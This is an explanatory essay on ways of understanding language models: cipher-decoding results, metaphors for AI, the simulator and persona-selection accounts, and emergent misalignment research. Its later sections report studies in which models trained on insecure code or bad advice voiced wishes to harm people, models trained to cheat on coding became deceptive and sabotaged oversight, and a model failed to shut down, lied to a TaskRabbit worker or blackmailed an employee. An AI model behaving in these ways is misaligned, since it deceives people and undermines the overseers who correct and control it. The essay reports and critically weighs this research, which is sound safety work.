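The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". For a perfect decoder, the first term on the right is zero for every sentence except the correct one, so it doesn't matter how unlikely that sentence is. But if the decoder is slightly unsure of the code, other sentences remain possible, and the more likely ones have an advantage.

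In one decoding test, the correct answer ended "their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Shifting each letter 13 places turns "chanted" into "punagrq" and "changed" into "punatrq", which differ by one letter. To use invented numbers, suppose a model reading "punagrq" gives that string a probability of 0.9 if the word is "chanted" and 0.05 if it is "changed", and that "changed" is 100 times as likely in such a sentence. The odds in favour of "changed" are then 100 × 0.05 to 1 × 0.9, or 5 to 0.9, so the model gives the wrong word a probability of about 85%.

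When the shift is rare, the model has learned so little about the code that its output depends almost entirely on the second term. GPT-4 decoded one message with a shift of 10 as Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, though the message was about a university professor. McCoy and colleagues offer their explanation at Marr's computational level, without claiming that the network multiplies these probabilities internally. Many different procedures could produce the same behavior.

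McCoy and colleagues' 2024 journal version adds three more models. Four of the five did noticeably better at a shift of 13, and the fifth, Gemini 1.0, decoded almost nothing. Claude 3 also handled some rare shifts well, so it had probably learned something closer to the general procedure.

McCoy and colleagues didn't test people. They suspect that people would vary less between common and rare tasks, but note that people also do better at tasks they have practised and read likely sentences more easily. It's safe to assume that people would find the common and rare ciphers equally hard, because the procedure is the same. That assumption is less safe for another of their pairs, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit and a similar formula that nobody uses, since many people know the first by heart.

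### Do reasoning models still show it?

McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model released in September 2024, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). o1 did about as well on most of the rare tasks as on the common ones, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely.

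The researchers then made the tasks harder, in case o1 had scored too high for a difference to show. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12, but only when the sentences were unusual. It formed acronyms almost equally well from first letters (100% accuracy) and second letters (99.9%), but used far more tokens for the second letters.

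A model that writes out its steps still tends towards likely text, because it produces the steps by predicting tokens too. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which a model had to decode "udnler coptzh", which is the nonsense string "rakibo zlmqwe" with each letter shifted by 3. The model described the procedure correctly and decoded the second word correctly, but turned the first into "ranker", a real word. One example is weak evidence, but *CipherBank* (2025) also reports that models often got names wrong in two harder ciphers, and names are hard to guess from context.

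Newer models may decode any shift almost perfectly, particularly if they can run a program, since the same code works for a shift of 12 or 13. This wouldn't refute McCoy and colleagues, who claim only that rare tasks are harder for a language model than common ones. Astra's proofs don't refute them either. Training on checkable problems also shapes a model, and McCoy and colleagues say a full account must include every kind of training.

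The risk of that flexibility is that AI researchers could explain any result by some feature of training, just as biologists can invent an evolutionary purpose for almost any trait. The cipher results are convincing because McCoy and colleagues derived their prediction from the training task and could check it against counts of how common each shift was.

### Do metaphors change what people do?

Melanie Mitchell argued in *Science* in 2024 that metaphors for AI affect how people use the systems, how researchers study them and how lawmakers regulate them. In copyright, for example, a company may seem to need no permission from authors if training is like a student reading in a library, but permission seems much more necessary if the model is a compressed copy of their books. Matthijs Maas's review, *AI is Like…* (2023), lists 55 analogies for AI, discusses what some of them imply for policy,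 and describes earlier disputes in which the choice of analogy influenced internet regulation. Such cases are hard to interpret because lawyers and lobbyists often choose the analogy that suits the result they already want.

In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over a year and identified 20 common ones. The metaphors became warmer and more human-like over that time, and what they implied about AI helped predict how much people trusted it and were willing to use it. But people who already trust AI may prefer friendlier metaphors.

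In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, fewer participants ended up relying on the AI for every question when the researchers called it a black box than when they presented it as human-like. The groups were small, so this is only modest evidence that a description can change how people use a system. The study did not compare the parrot, ghost and library metaphors.

### Using several at once

Most of these metaphors cover different things, so people can often combine them. Suppose a lawyer asks a model to draft a contract with a notice period of 29 days. A person would find 29 no harder to write than 30, but McCoy and colleagues' approach predicts that the model may write 30 instead because it is more common. The blurred-copy metaphor gives the lawyer a reason to check any court case the model cites. Thinking of the model as a cultural technology raises the question of whose contracts it learned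 from, perhaps mostly American ones. If the model adds that it feels uneasy about a clause, the ghost metaphor is a reminder that lawyers write such things too. The actor metaphor raises the question of whose part the model is playing.

Some of these metaphors conflict. If a model is a parrot, it can't produce a proof unlike anything in its training text, while McCoy and colleagues' approach implies only that such a proof will be harder to produce than a familiar one. Astra's results favour the second view. The ghost and cultural technology metaphors differ on whether a model is a kind of mind. Karpathy places it in a space of possible intelligences, whereas Farrell and colleagues think it's a mistake to treat it mainly as an intelligent agent. The Erdős problems can't settle that disagreement, because both sides could accept every proof.

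## Can one imagine being the character a language model plays?

Imagining oneself adding 36 and 59 reveals little about how Claude does it. But users often want to know whether an assistant will admit a mistake or refuse a request. An assistant's replies read like the words of a character, usually a polite and knowledgeable helper, and people are practiced at predicting characters. A reader halfway through a detective novel can guess that the inspector will refuse a bribe without knowing how the novelist works. Several researchers have proposed treating language models in a similar way, by imagining the character, or persona, instead of the network.

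### The simulator and its characters

The pseudonymous writer janus made this proposal in *Simulators*, an online essay from September 2022. Earlier writers on AI safety had expected an advanced AI to be an agent that pursues its own goals, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, janus argued that language models such as GPT were none of these. The essay compares a model to the laws of physics, which apply equally to a rock and to a person with plans. The same model can continue a saint's sermon or a murderer's confession, and the aims in the text belong to that character.

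Shanahan developed a similar view with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They suggested describing a chatbot as playing a character, so that we can say what the character "believes" without attributing the belief to the network. They also pointed out a difference from a human actor. Suppose a chatbot says it has thought of an object and invites the user to guess it in twenty questions. A person would have chosen the object at the start. But if the user gives up and regenerates the final reply several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers.

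Self-projection is more likely to work here than in arithmetic. Training on human text rewards a network for predicting what a person wrote next, so its output should often match what someone in the character's position would say, whatever calculations produce it.

### How training could select a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out Anthropic's version of this idea, which they say is not original. They start with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. In one example, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model needs some representation of what each of them knows and wants. After training on enough text like this, it can produce many kinds of characters, including fictional robots.

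Developers then train the model on conversations between a user and an assistant, and reward the replies they prefer. Marks and colleagues think this training mostly selects and refines one of the characters the model can already produce. *The Persona Selection Model* describes the process in terms of probability. Pretraining leaves the model with many hypotheses about what the assistant is like. Each training example gives more weight to characters likely to reply that way and less to the rest. A range of characters remains after training, and the conversation can shift the balance between them.

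Some of the evidence is anecdotal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why people crave sugar by referring to "our ancestors", and a Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. These slips make sense if the model draws on human characters. The first is weak evidence, though, because "our ancestors" is a common phrase in writing about diet, and a model might produce it for that reason alone.

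### Insecure code and bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more informative result in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. They called this effect emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned if it acts against the aims or values that its developers intended. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational.

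*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to training on bad advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. A version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice gave robbing a bank as its first suggestion when asked for ways to make money quickly.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured the effect in four open models, using medical, legal and security advice. They asked each model eight open questions, repeating each question 30 times, and had another language model grade the answers. After training on subtly harmful advice, between 16.7% and 35% of answers were misaligned. After training on good advice about the same subjects, at most 0.42% were misaligned, or one answer in 240.

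Marks and colleagues explain such results by asking what sort of person would write the training examples. Someone who keeps putting security flaws into other people's programs without telling them is probably malicious, and may say malicious things about other subjects too. But if a user asks for a flawed program to use in a lesson, a decent teacher would supply it, so supplying it isn't evidence of malice. This explanation therefore predicts that a model will say malicious things about other subjects after the first kind of training but not the second.

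An obvious objection is that bad code usually comes from careless programmers, who have no wish to rule the world. Repetition partly answers this. To use invented numbers, suppose a careful programmer leaves a flaw in 1% of programs, a careless one in 30% and a saboteur in 90%. If the user asks for a flaw, all three are equally likely to provide it. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities for who wrote the code:

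| Writer | At the start | After one flawed program | After ten in a row | After ten that the user asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 98% | 60% | Almost 0% | 98% |
| Careless | 1.9% | 35% | 0.03% | 1.9% |
| Saboteur | 0.1% | 5% | 99.97% | 0.1% |

Carelessness is a much better explanation than sabotage for one flawed program, but a very poor explanation for ten in a row, because a careless programmer would have got some of them right.

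Real training follows this rule only loosely. Thousands of bad examples should leave no doubt that the character is a saboteur, yet most answers from Vetter and colleagues' models weren't misaligned. Perhaps a saboteur would hide his intentions much of the time, or perhaps training doesn't weigh evidence in this way. The explanation also came after the result. Someone who had asked the question beforehand might have expected only a bad programmer.

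Another of Betley and colleagues' experiments is harder to explain without something like a character. They trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began answering other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, its answers put the number of US states at 38. A person trying to imagine who would use such bird names might well have thought of a Victorian naturalist.

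### Simpler explanations

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to narrow training that erodes a model's safety training. If so, the model could have given malicious answers all along, and the insecure code only weakened the safety training that prevented them. This doesn't explain why similar code had no such effect when the examples presented it as educational. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, so it had little safety training to erode. It gave bad answers in a few narrow areas to begin with, but became broadly misaligned only after training on bad advice, and to about the same degree as the ordinary version.

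Wang and colleagues found that models trained on obviously wrong advice, such as never seeing a doctor, gave more satirical or absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. We would expect roughly this if we imagined the writers, since people who give ridiculous advice are often joking. If training only strengthened a general tendency to give bad answers, the kind of bad advice shouldn't much affect the kind of bad answers.

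Vetter and colleagues cite a third explanation, by Minegishi and colleagues (2026). A network represents many more features than it has units, so the features overlap, and strengthening one can strengthen its neighbours. Training examples whose features lie close to toxic ones are more likely to cause emergent misalignment. This account may describe how a network selects a character, though it doesn't mention characters. If writers who show one trait also tend to show another, training on their text could place the features for those traits close together.

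### Villains among the features

Wang and colleagues also looked for characters in GPT-4o's activations. They trained a second network to break the activations down into 2.1 million features, and compared the features' activity before and after GPT-4o's training on bad advice. They then took 1,000 of the features that had become more active and added them, one at a time, to the original model's activations, much as Lindsey added the vector for bread.

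The feature that most influenced misalignment was normally active on text by or about morally questionable characters, especially their quoted speech. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm. In a separate experiment, the team rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for giving wrong advice, and its chain of thought sometimes included references to playing a different character, such as a "bad boy".

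The feature's name could be a wishful mnemonic of the kind McDermott complained about, but the researchers' interventions give the name some support. Vetter and colleagues chose 126 features from their four models because the descriptions suggested things like manipulation, sarcasm or safety. About 20% of these caused misalignment when added to a well-behaved model, while features drawn at random from the same pool almost never did. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, adding one feature connected with "evil" versions of an assistant made 62% of answers misaligned, more than any of the training on bad advice had. The descriptions were therefore a useful guide, though most of the chosen features did not cause misalignment.

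Their next result fits the persona account less easily. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated the influential features. Many of the documents they found were about villains and domination. If a villain's words are enough to turn an assistant into a villain, training on these documents should have made models misaligned. But when the researchers trained models on the documents as replies to suitable requests, at most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and in that case about a third of all answers were incoherent. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new requests and replies inspired by the same documents. Training Gemma 3 on these made up to 10.4% of its answers misaligned, with far fewer incoherent ones. When the new pairs were inspired by random documents instead, 4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned.

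The persona question may still explain this. Someone who posts a description of a villain is probably a fan of the story, but someone who answers a request for help in a villainous way is behaving as a villain. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that training attaches an existing character to the assistant's role. But they couldn't tell whether the result came from the format or from something about model-written text. If it came from something about the text, imagining the writer wouldn't have predicted it.

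### A character that depends on the setting

A small change to the prompt can bring out a different character in a language model, whereas we expect a kind colleague to still be kind next week. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide it instead of removing it. A model may answer ordinary questions well, giving users a misleadingly good impression, but become malicious when the prompt resembles its earlier training. In versions of GPT-4o trained partly on insecure code, prompts that began with a code template tended to produce the most misaligned answers. Describing the model as a Python programmer had a more moderate effect.

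*The Persona Selection Model* allows for this, since it claims only that training leaves a range of characters. Marks and colleagues also allow for behaviour that suits no character. For example, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. They compare this to an actor trying to follow inconsistent stage directions. They compare miscounting the letters in "strawberry" to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C, perhaps because the author doesn't know better.

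Each of these explanations is plausible, but together they could account for almost any behaviour. Human-like behaviour would count as evidence for the character, inconsistent behaviour as a change of character, and bizarre behaviour as poor acting. To test the theory, researchers have to say beforehand which kind of behaviour they expect.

Imagining a single person can mislead, as an example from Marks and colleagues shows. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice, who knows about the Olympics and lies. Or it could play Alice most of the time and, whenever the Olympics come up, switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who is telling the truth. Users would get the same denial either way.

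### Rewards for results

The case for imagining a character rests on the model's training on human text, but developers increasingly reward models for results instead, such as passing a program's tests. Networks have learned chess and Go from such rewards alone, with no human games to imitate, so any aims they might have can't come from a human character. Marks and colleagues accept that much more training of this kind could give a language model aims that belong to none of its characters. They say they didn't notice their account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased this training, but they didn't measure its usefulness.

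A reader commenting on the post suggested that such training would distort the assistant's character over time without replacing it. One of its writers compared this to the forelimbs of mammals, which share an origin but now look very different. If that is right, imagining a person would gradually become less reliable, and users might not notice.

Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems. The models gave no malicious answers on the main test, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. That still sounds like a recognisable person, one who cheats and covers it up but doesn't want to take over the world. However, the study was preliminary and covered one kind of cheating, and training has grown a good deal since.

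### Talking apes and scheming machines

Imagining a character also encourages people to supply motives for its actions. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), criticises research on whether AI systems "scheme", or covertly pursue goals that conflict with people's. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

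A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers took this as a new phrase, but they hadn't counted how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense. Herbert Terrace later recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, systematically. He found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim seemed to sign more or less at random until he got what he wanted. One sequence of 16 signs consisted entirely of requests for an orange.

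Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the research on scheming. Some of its best-known evidence is anecdotal. For instance, people often repeat that GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test meant to keep out bots, but they seldom add that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Other studies lack a comparison that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. Models told both to finish a set of problems and to shut down sometimes failed to shut down. The conflicting instructions could explain this without any sinister motive, just as they could if a model told to recommend two different desserts wavered between them.

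They also compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly. We can't learn from the performance whether the actor would hurt anyone at home. In one study they discuss, a model acting as a company's assistant learned of an employee's affair and used it for blackmail, in a scenario that left few other ways to reach its goal. Someone who imagined a character in a thriller could have predicted this. If the same person imagined an assistant in an ordinary office, they might not expect blackmail, and the experiment doesn't show that they would be wrong.

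Summerfield and colleagues expect the objection that a single example is enough to reveal a danger, and they answer that one wrong line call doesn't show that a tennis player cheats. They concede that AI systems, unlike chimpanzees, are improving quickly, and that waiting for every control could make a study too late to be useful. They also accept that a model able to scheme poses a risk even if it doesn't tend to, but they consider that risk smaller because people can tell an obedient model what to do. That is less reassuring when the model has real powers, because an assistant that is only acting out a threat could still send it if it had access to a company's email.

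They praise the original work on emergent misalignment for carefully testing the conditions under which it occurs. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge an objection by Vansh Gupta and colleagues (2026) that the standard test for emergent misalignment is unrealistic and that its results depend on choices such as the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. The grading seems fairly sound, since in another study two people agreed with the automatic grader on 91% and 93% of answers.

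### Which questions suit this method?

Imagining the writer has worked best for predicting how narrow training will change a model's behaviour on other subjects. In the successful cases, the training examples looked like an assistant's replies and consistently suggested one kind of person. The educational control mattered because it changed what the code implied about its writer. Even then, the method predicted only the direction of the change. Nobody could have worked out by imagining a saboteur that 17% of one model's answers would be misaligned and 35% of another's.

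The method has not proved reliable for judging which tasks will be hard for a model. A character who knows advanced mathematics should be able to count the letters in a word, but a model playing that character can fail to do so. The method also does not justify inferring a hidden motive from one striking conversation, or assuming that a model's character in a chat will carry over when it writes code. Too few tests exist to say how well the method works for models trained largely by rewarding results.

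Whom people imagine also matters. In He and colleagues' experiment, participants who gave away more money expected an AI to give away more as well. Someone trying to predict an assistant's reply should start from its training and the prompt, and imagine a person who would plausibly write that kind of reply, who may have little in common with the user.
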